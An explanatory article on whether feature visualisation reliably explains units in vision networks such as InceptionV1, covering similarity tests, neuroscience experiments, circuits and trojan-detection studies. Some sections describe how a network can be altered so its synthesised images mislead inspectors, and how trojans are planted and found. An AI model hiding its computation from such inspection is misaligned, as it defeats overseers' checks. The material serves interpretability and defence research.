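Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesised images mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. They tested an ordinary InceptionV1 to find out whether the images are also unreliable in unaltered networks.

They reasoned that a good synthesised image of a cat should activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. They used the class logits, because researchers know what each of these units is supposed to detect. The procedure was:

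1. Choose ten classes at random and synthesise ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017).
2. Run these images and ImageNet photographs through the network, leaving out photographs that it misclassifies.
3. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for a synthesised image and a photograph of the same class.
4. Measure the same similarity for two photographs of one class and for two photographs of different classes.
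5. Rescale the results so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

The measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations rather than their sizes. If three neurons have activations of 1, 2 and 5 for one image and 10, 30 and 900 for another, the rank correlation is 1. A synthesised image therefore doesn't get a lower similarity score simply because it activates every neuron more strongly.

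To illustrate the rescaling, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, while photographs of a cat and an aeroplane have a correlation of 0.3. A synthesised cat image with a correlation of 0.32 to the cat photographs would score (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

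The scores were low in the middle layers, where units respond to more complex patterns, as well as in the earliest layers. Differences in the earliest layers alone would matter little, since a picture can show the right object with unusual colours or textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how the network processes photographs.

Ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain why synthesised images follow an unusual path through the network. The researchers tested this with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, two photographs of the same class from either collection were much more similar to each other than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs. Synthesised images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO, though, so extreme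 unfamiliarity could still explain their unusual path.

The test gives weaker evidence about what causes a unit to respond. The correlation covers every neuron in a layer, including those that react to the background and don't affect the cat logit, so a synthesised image could activate the important neurons correctly and still score badly because of the others. The rescaled score is also sensitive where the two kinds of photograph pairs have nearly the same correlation, and the researchers left out the few layers where they differed by less than 0.01. Finally, the result covers one network, its class logits and a synthesis method from 2017. Methods that produce more natural images, such as MACO or VITAL, might score higher.

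Passing the test wouldn't prove that an image is reliable either. A realistic synthesised image of a cow on grass could pass even if the unit detected only the grass.

### Are more linear units easier to understand?

If simple functions are more predictable from their extremes, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1 for which they had human scores from the forced-choice task. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that strongly activated it and ran 512 steps of feature visualisation. At each step they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next one. A linear unit has the same gradient everywhere, so the angle would always be zero.

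The rank correlation between the angle and people's scores was −0.36 when the researchers used only the first few steps. People tended to do better on units whose gradients turned less, but the relationship was weak. The angle accounts for about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the units' ranks.

Including all 512 steps weakened the correlation. A second measure, how far the search's path deviated from a straight line between the photograph and the final image, did not correlate with people's scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary. They suggest training networks to be more linear and checking whether people then find their units easier to interpret, which would be a much better test than comparing existing units.

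### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem proves that for any way of reading the pictures, a misleading function exists, but not that trained networks contain many such functions. A way of reading the pictures that isn't guaranteed to work for every function may still work for nearly all the functions in a given network.

The table's row on trained networks doesn't close this gap. A function belongs in that row if it is the best possible fit to some set of training data, and that data can be invented for the proof. For the late riser, the labels can be almost always 0 for dark and mid-grey pixels and 1 for white ones. This shows that training alone doesn't make a unit predictable. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on millions of photographs tends to produce predictable units, but they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network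 could easily learn.

The forced-choice experiments provide some evidence about the average case, because people who saw synthesised images did clearly better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because for each unit that people interpret correctly, there is another possible function that would produce the same pictures and that people would misinterpret. But that function need not occur in real networks. If real networks contained as many misleading units as helpful ones, people would have averaged about 50%.

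However, that advantage almost disappeared when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme test photographs. The theorem doesn't imply that this will happen in any particular network, but it shows that this kind of failure is possible.

Researchers usually look at top-activating patches as well as synthesised images, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend. The patches pass the path-similarity test, but only because they are photographs. Looking at them doesn't restore the guarantee, because two functions can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and still differ on very similar images.

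A random sample of photographs is more useful than the ten that activate a unit most, because it allows a statistical conclusion without any assumption about the function. Suppose a researcher writes a description of a unit, then uses it to predict the unit's responses to 100 random photographs. If 95 predictions are correct, the success rate on similar photographs is probably between about 89% and 98%. The description may still fail on other kinds of image. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploring what a unit might do rather than for confirming it.

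### Testing synthesised images on the brain

The program that synthesises an image for an artificial unit also computes the unit's activation, so researchers know that the image activates it. For a real neuron, they have to test this in an animal. Neuroscientists fit a model that predicts the neuron's firing from the activations of an artificial network, synthesise an image that the model predicts will activate the neuron, and then show the image to the animal. The neuron may not respond as predicted.

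In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo synthesised images to drive neural activity in V4, an area in the middle of the monkey's visual system. MIT News described the work as the most rigorous test so far of models of the visual cortex. The images drove most of the recorded sites to higher activity than natural images did. The researchers were only partly able to control neighbouring sites separately when their receptive fields overlapped.

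In the same year, Ponce and colleagues used the neuron itself instead of a model. They showed monkeys images from a learned generator, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new images from those that made the neuron fire most. An image that makes the neuron fire strongly can't be exploiting a quirk of a model's gradients, although the generator still limits which images can appear. Wang and Ponce (2026) have since compared several stages of the visual system by using neurons' responses to steer a generator. Wang explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026) that a neuron that responds to a cat is not necessarily a "cat neuron", because people chose the test images and may have left out the patterns that excite it more.

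The approach also works to some extent in people. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) fitted a model that predicts brain-scan responses from about 78,000 features of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1. They used the Fourier method to synthesise images for five brain regions and showed them to two participants in a scanner. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for the other regions. The differences were statistically significant in three regions for one participant and in one for the other. Images based on the average of four people's models also worked in four new people, with significant differences in three regions.

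These experiments show that an optimised image can reveal something about a system other than the network that produced it. But they mostly test whether the neuron or region responds strongly to an image at the top of the model's range. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about every response between the lowest and the highest, just as the late riser's values at both ends don't show that it stays near zero at mid-grey.

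### Eleven levels instead of one maximum

A stricter test is to synthesise images for a series of activation levels. For each level t, a program can, for example, minimise (a(x) − t)² instead of maximising a(x).

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, ran such a test in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the monkey's visual system. They compared models based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on one trained to resist adversarial examples. They fitted both models to neural responses to 800 photographs, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

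The researchers then used each model separately to alter ten photographs in 11 steps each. The model predicted that these steps would lower the firing of a chosen neural site, leave it unchanged or raise it. The researchers showed the images to the monkey the next day. The average correlation between predicted and recorded responses across five sites was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308.

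A correlation can be fairly high even if the response doesn't increase smoothly from image to image. If a site fired only for the last of eleven images, the correlation would be 0.5. If it was silent for the first five images and fired at full strength for the other six, the correlation would be 0.87. The average correlation alone can't distinguish a gradual increase from a jump in the middle, so a reader also needs to see the response at each step. Prince and colleagues describe the responses to the robust network's images as graded.

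They also synthesised images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Images altered using the robust network emphasised the contours of faces, while those altered using the ordinary network relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026), from the same group, reports a larger comparison. Leading models that had seemed equally good at predicting neurons' responses differed when the researchers used them to synthesise images for 11 firing rates, some far outside the neurons' normal range. An earlier abstract, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), reports graded control with both an adversarially trained vision transformer and a ResNet, with correlations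 above 0.8 at some recording sites.

Wang, Prince and colleagues report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that the models that fail tend to make high-frequency changes, which have less effect on neurons. These changes resemble the noise in unregularised feature visualisation, which does raise an artificial unit's activation. But when an artificial network is used to model a neuron, its sensitivity to such noise can be a property that the neuron doesn't share, and comparing the two on photographs may not reveal the difference.

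Researchers can also design images to produce a chosen pattern of activity across several neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes small changes to 50 photographs, designed to raise activity at some of ten IT sites and lower it at others in chosen proportions. Across four experiments in three monkeys, the change in the intended direction was several times larger than the unintended change. These experiments test the model's predictions near ordinary photographs, where feature visualisation provides the least information.

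Some real neurons may be much more predictable than the theorem's worst case. Karantzas and colleagues arranged photographs by similarity along a line from a neuron's least exciting features to its most exciting ones. In both mice and monkeys, the neuron's activity changed roughly linearly along that line. For a neuron like this, the responses at the two ends predict the responses between them, as in the table's row for a linear function with one input. But the late and early risers have the same two ends, so researchers have to record a neuron's responses to the images in between to learn whether it is linear.

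## From single units to the whole network

How a network uses a unit depends on the later layers, which multiply the unit's activation by their own weights. Synthesised images and top-activating patches contain no information about those weights, because researchers obtain both using only the layers up to the unit.

### What a unit does for later layers

A unit's receptive field depends on its incoming connections. Its outgoing connections form what neuroscientists call its "projective field", the units that receive its output and the weight each gives it. If a unit has an activation of 5 and three units in the next layer give it weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0, it adds 4 to the first unit's sum, subtracts 3 from the second's and has no effect on the third's. Changing these weights would change what the unit does in the network, but its synthesised image would stay the same.

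In 1988, Lehky and Sejnowski trained a small artificial network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. Geirhos and colleagues cite units in this network that seemed to be edge detectors but whose outgoing connections showed that they distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones.

*SALVE* has a more recent case, from a ResNet-18 trained to sort photographs into ten classes. A sparse autoencoder found a feature that responds to tower-like shapes, and its top images included both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. To find out how the network used the feature, Vegard Flovik, who developed the method, edited the last layer. He replaced each weight w with

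w·max(0, 1 − α|c|)

where c is the contribution of the feature's direction to the activation that the weight multiplies, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2 and c = 0.4, the weight shrinks to a fifth of its value. The edited network got worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly any worse at churches. Flovik suggests that churches have other distinctive features, such as steeples and stained glass. The edit also made the network slightly better at recognising chain saws, so the tower feature had apparently been counting against that class. None of this could have been read off the top images.

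### Channels that never respond to a photograph

Some channels have no role in classifying photographs. Geirhos and colleagues ran ImageNet's training images through four networks and counted the "silent" neurons and channels, whose activation was zero for every image.

| Network | Silent neurons | Silent channels | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100,585 | 8 | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 218,994 | 156 | 0.69% |
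| ResNet-152 | 669,973 | 433 | 0.60% |
| InceptionV1 | 11 | 0 | 0% |

A single neuron may be inactive only because its pattern never appears in the part of the photograph it covers. An inactive channel is less ambiguous, because its filter did not respond at any position in about 1.28 million images.

The researchers then synthesised images for five silent channels and five active ones from the same layer of ResNet-50. The two sets of images showed no obvious differences. Synthesis isn't restricted to photographs, so it can find a pattern that activates a channel even if no photograph does. A person looking at the result would see an ordinary picture and might give the channel a name, although the channel passes nothing to the next layer for any training image.

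Searching for top-activating patches would immediately expose a silent channel, because no patch would activate it. The problem also barely affects InceptionV1, the source of most published pictures. But a channel can respond strongly to photographs and still have almost no effect on later layers if the weights connecting it to them are close to zero. Neither feature visualisation nor image patches would reveal that.

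Geirhos and colleagues also deceived feature visualisation by adding an extra filter to every channel in one layer of ResNet-50, with a bias so negative that the filter stayed at zero for photographs. The network's accuracy didn't change. Feature visualisation reaches much higher activations than photographs do, so the extra filters switched on during the search and determined the synthesised images. All 512 channels in the layer then had almost the same image, although they still computed different things for photographs.

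For InceptionV1 they built a small group of units that makes a unit A behave like one unit, F, for photographs and like another, D, during feature visualisation. In simplified form, it is

A = ReLU(F − kE) + ReLU(D − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large constant, and E comes from a classifier that outputs 0 for a photograph and 1 for a synthesised image. With F = 3, D = 7 and k = 100, A is 3 for a photograph and 7 during the search. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, and the network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Since D can be anything, the researchers could make A's synthesised image show the Mona Lisa. Someone who checked only the picture and the accuracy would find nothing wrong, but anyone who read the weights could find the extra units and connections.

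### The car detector

A circuit is a group of units and the weights between them that together compute something identifiable. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided reverse engineering a network into two steps: correctly understanding all the neurons, then understanding the weights that connect them. Pictures of units are part of the first step. Without them, a researcher can see that channel 237 excites channel 447 but not what either channel detects.

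The best-known example is the car detector in InceptionV1's module mixed4c, which Olah and colleagues describe in *Zoom In*. Three of its main inputs are units in the previous module that seem to detect windows, wheels and the bodies of cars. For each input channel, the car detector has a 5×5 grid of weights. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and those for wheels are the other way round. The unit therefore responds to windows above wheels.

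Here is a version with only two rows:

| | Windows | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −1 | 1 |

If a car's windows in the top row and wheels in the bottom row each have an activation of 2, the sum is 4. An upside-down car gives −4, and wheels in both rows give 0. A synthesised image can show windows above wheels, but the weights also show that a misplaced wheel counts against a car. A BagNet, which adds up evidence from patches regardless of position, would count that wheel as evidence for a car.

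The network splits these weights across two layers. The first compresses 512 incoming channels to 24, and the second applies 5×5 filters to those 24. Researchers multiply the two layers' weights together to get the effective weights between channels they can interpret. This ignores the ReLU in between, so the result is approximate. The car detector has 512 × 25 = 12,800 effective weights, and researchers concentrate on the largest.

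A large weight isn't always important. A unit's contribution to another is its activation times the weight between them, so a weight of 2 has little effect if the first unit rarely responds to photographs. The interpretation also depends on naming the units correctly. When Cammarata reinterpreted the "dog" units that take input from the car detector, the weights stayed the same, but the circuit no longer looked like evidence for superposition.

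*Zoom In* describes other circuits that combine curves into circles, and eyes, snouts, fur and tongues into dogs' heads. Most of these accounts rest on judgement about what the units detect, but researchers have tested one family of units much more thoroughly.

### Testing the curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study InceptionV1's curve-detecting units partly because researchers disagreed about whether networks contain meaningful features. They report finding such units in every vision model they had explored in detail.

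In one test of the curve detectors, a program drew curves with many combinations of radius and orientation and recorded each unit's activation. These images weren't made by gradient ascent, so they can't contain the patterns it adds to raise an activation. They also lack the backgrounds and textures that accompany curves in photographs. The detectors responded strongly to curves near their preferred orientation, over a range of radii, which is good evidence that a curve alone is enough to activate them.

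A tuning curve shows how a unit's activation changes as one property of the image varies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains the method with another family of units, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The researchers generated such a pattern and rotated it step by step. They also measured how the curve detectors responded to curves at different orientations, and rotated photographs that strongly activated one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of a detector for a neighbouring orientation rose.

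A tuning curve shows how a unit responds between its extremes, which its maximum alone can't show. It could distinguish the late riser from the early riser in the previous section. But it follows only one property at a time, and researchers have to think of that property first. A unit that responded to both curves and fur could have a perfect tuning curve for orientation, which would not reveal the response to fur. When studying features from sparse autoencoders, Gorton checked for this kind of mistake by looking at random photographs from ten evenly spaced bands of activation between zero and the maximum.

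The third test asked whether the researchers understood the circuit well enough to build it themselves. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out how InceptionV1 detects curves from its weights, then wrote the weights of a new network by hand. The main idea is that a curve consists of short lines whose angle changes along its length. This toy filter detects an arch from three kinds of line at three positions:

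| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Level line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right, so it scores 3. A straight level line scores 1, and a valley scores −1. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, the activations are 2, 0 and 0.

The hand-written detectors' responses approximated those of InceptionV1's own detectors across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description, since an important mistake about the algorithm would probably have made the responses differ. It doesn't prove that they would match on photographs, where the original units may also respond to things the researchers left out.

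### Summarising many units at once

A researcher can't inspect every unit and weight in this way, so several methods summarise the activity of a whole layer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined feature visualisation with the activations for one photograph. At each position, it showed the active channels as synthesised images, of floppy ears or snouts for example, instead of as a list of numbers. It also synthesised single images that represented all the activations at each position, and used matrix factorisation to sort hundreds of channels into a few groups. To connect these pictures with the network's decision, it estimated how much each position or group contributed to a class logit.

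The summary covers only one photograph. In 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues extended the idea to a million images with activation atlases. The procedure is:

1. Run a million images through the network and record the activations of one layer at one random position in each image. For a layer with 512 channels, this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Use a program such as UMAP to arrange the lists on a flat map, so that similar lists tend to lie close together.
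3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average, treating it as a direction in activation space.
5. Display the images in their cells. The average contribution to each class logit can be added as a label.

On the resulting map, for example, animal fur gradually turns into grass as the viewer moves from one region to another. The map shows combinations of units that occur together in photographs, which individual synthesised images don't.

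However, averaging can create combinations that never occur. Suppose each list gives the activations for fur and grass, and half the lists in a cell are (4, 0) while half are (0, 4). The average is (2, 2), so the synthesised image may show furry grass, although no photograph in the cell activated both units. Averaging can also hide rare cases. If 995 lists are (0, 1) and five are (10, 0), the average is (0.05, 0.995), and the strong response in the five images almost disappears. A finer grid helps, but it produces more pictures to inspect. Reducing 512 numbers to two coordinates also distorts distances, so neighbouring cells aren't always closely related.

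Despite these limits, Carter and colleagues used the atlases to predict mistakes. In one comparison, the evidence for a great white shark included a pattern like the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the photograph as a great white shark. Researchers can therefore use an atlas to design experiments that don't use synthesised images and whose results anyone can check.

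### Can pictures reveal planted faults?

Successful examples like the baseball don't show how often pictures help, because researchers rarely publish cases where the pictures failed to reveal a fault. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often they help by planting faults, which security researchers call trojans. The team trained a ResNet-50 further on images, some of them altered or mislabelled, so that a certain trigger would produce a certain wrong label.

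The network had 12 trojans, four of each of these kinds:

| Kind | Example of a trigger | Wrong label | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | The whole image repainted to look like elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

The researchers altered one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style trojan, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural-object trojan. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would have given little sign of the trojans.

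They then used nine methods to produce ten images for each trojan. They gave each method the wrong label that the trojan caused, but not the trigger. A thousand people took part, in groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw all of them. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single method, people found the fault 49% of the time on average. Images made with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing sign of helping. Images made with a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its coordinates were among the most helpful. Both methods made images for the same network's logits, so the difference came from the choice of image prior.

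Casper and colleagues also tested whether an output could be explained through the units that feed it. They doubled the activation of each unit in the second-to-last layer, found the ten that raised the target logit most, and synthesised an image for each. These images helped people less than an image of the logit itself. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and that each unit's image also contains much that is unrelated to the trigger. The result gives reason to doubt that a decision can be understood from a handful of important units, although the Fourier method's poor performance on the logits may also have contributed to it.

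Most of the more successful methods came from research on adversarial examples. They synthesise a patch that makes the network mislabel other photographs it is pasted into. A new method, SNAFUE, also searches for real image patches whose activations resemble those of the synthetic ones, because people can name a real object more easily than a strange synthesised texture.

No method helped people identify the style trojans. A repainted image has no single object to recognise, and a texture that fills the whole picture may be hard to express as a small patch. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the best overall result, but its lead wasn't statistically significant.

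The researchers separately tested 16 heatmap methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most were little or no better than a simple edge detector at marking the trigger. Synthesised images were therefore more useful for this task, even though they were made without access to the trigger.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports other teams' attempts to improve on these results. One entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record on the 12 original trojans. It trains an image generator to produce patches that make the network give the wrong label, and penalises patches that resemble the target class.

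That penalty addresses a basic problem with maximising a logit. The "bullfrog" logit responds to frogs as well as to the emoji, so maximising it may produce only frogs. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered the Prototype Generation method, found that a class's strong natural features tended to hide the trojan. They changed the objective and added a diversity term, but their images still showed the problem.

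The competition also included four secret trojans, which the teams could look for by any means:

| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Synthesised patches | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthesised images | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Synthesised images and captions | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | 1 of 4 |

The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, each of which could make the network give an unrelated label, such as "lawn mower" for the spoon. Finding these trojans was an achievement because they worked only 18–40% of the time.

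Both entries that found all four compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more sensitive the faulty network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network. This is a good way to find something an attacker has added. It would be less useful for a fault that comes from ImageNet itself, such as the dumbbells with arms attached, because the clean network would probably share it.

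The style trojans remained difficult in 2024. The tests also leave out much of the work of finding a real fault, because the teams knew which labels were affected. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary faults. However, a method that fails on 12 particular trojans may still be useful for other purposes.

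### The aim of a complete account

The researchers who studied InceptionV1 hoped to understand whole networks as well as find faults in them. *Curve Detectors* argues that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers would have a path to reverse engineering whole networks. *Zoom In* considers what people might learn by spending thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections.

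For InceptionV1, thousands of hours is a realistic estimate for the first of Olah's two steps, since its roughly 7,000 units would take 3,500 hours at half an hour each. The second step, checking the network's 6.8 million weights, would take almost 13 years without a break at one weight a minute. A complete account would therefore need general rules that cover many weights at once, as the description of the curve circuit does.

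Researchers also couldn't interpret polysemantic units, which Gorton describes as a roadblock for the original project. Gorton found that sparse autoencoder features in mixed3b are often spread over several of the module's branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there, so a researcher who studies one branch at a time can miss part of a feature.

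Cammarata's October 2026 essay revived the hope that researchers can interpret the units directly. He calls his retrained version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. This is a personal judgement, and interpretable units are only the first step towards understanding the whole network. A stronger test would be to use his descriptions of the units and weights to predict the network's mistakes on new images.

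Language-model researchers have started to run tests of this kind. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its role in circuits, tracing what activates it and how later neurons use it. In one test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations using only the neuron's description. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This resembles the hand-written curve detectors, except that the replacement comes from a description in words. In another test, AI agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments. This is a close equivalent of feature visualisation for language.

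Shone and Dunlap, in work for the Anthropic Fellows programme published in November 2026, focus on neurons' outputs. An automatic description of when their "John" neuron activates doesn't mention the name John, although the neuron adds that name in both of their examples. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Lehky and Sejnowski's point about the projective field thus applies to language models too, and looking at outputs can make some neurons easier to interpret.

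A network can be hard to understand even when its individual units are easy to understand. A person could understand every one of the roughly 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai counted for one prediction and still have no short explanation of why the model chose the word it did.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proven difficult, and the team now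 gives priority to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools for monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

The change reflects urgency as well as difficulty. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models and to detect reasoning that the models don't write down. Neither reason shows that a complete account is impossible, least of all for a small vision network. Qwen3-32B, one of the language models in Cammarata's essay, has nearly 5,000 times as many parameters as InceptionV1. Researchers could extend the curve-detector test to every layer of a network of InceptionV1's size. They would replace the learned weights with ones written from their own descriptions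 and measure how much accuracy the network keeps.
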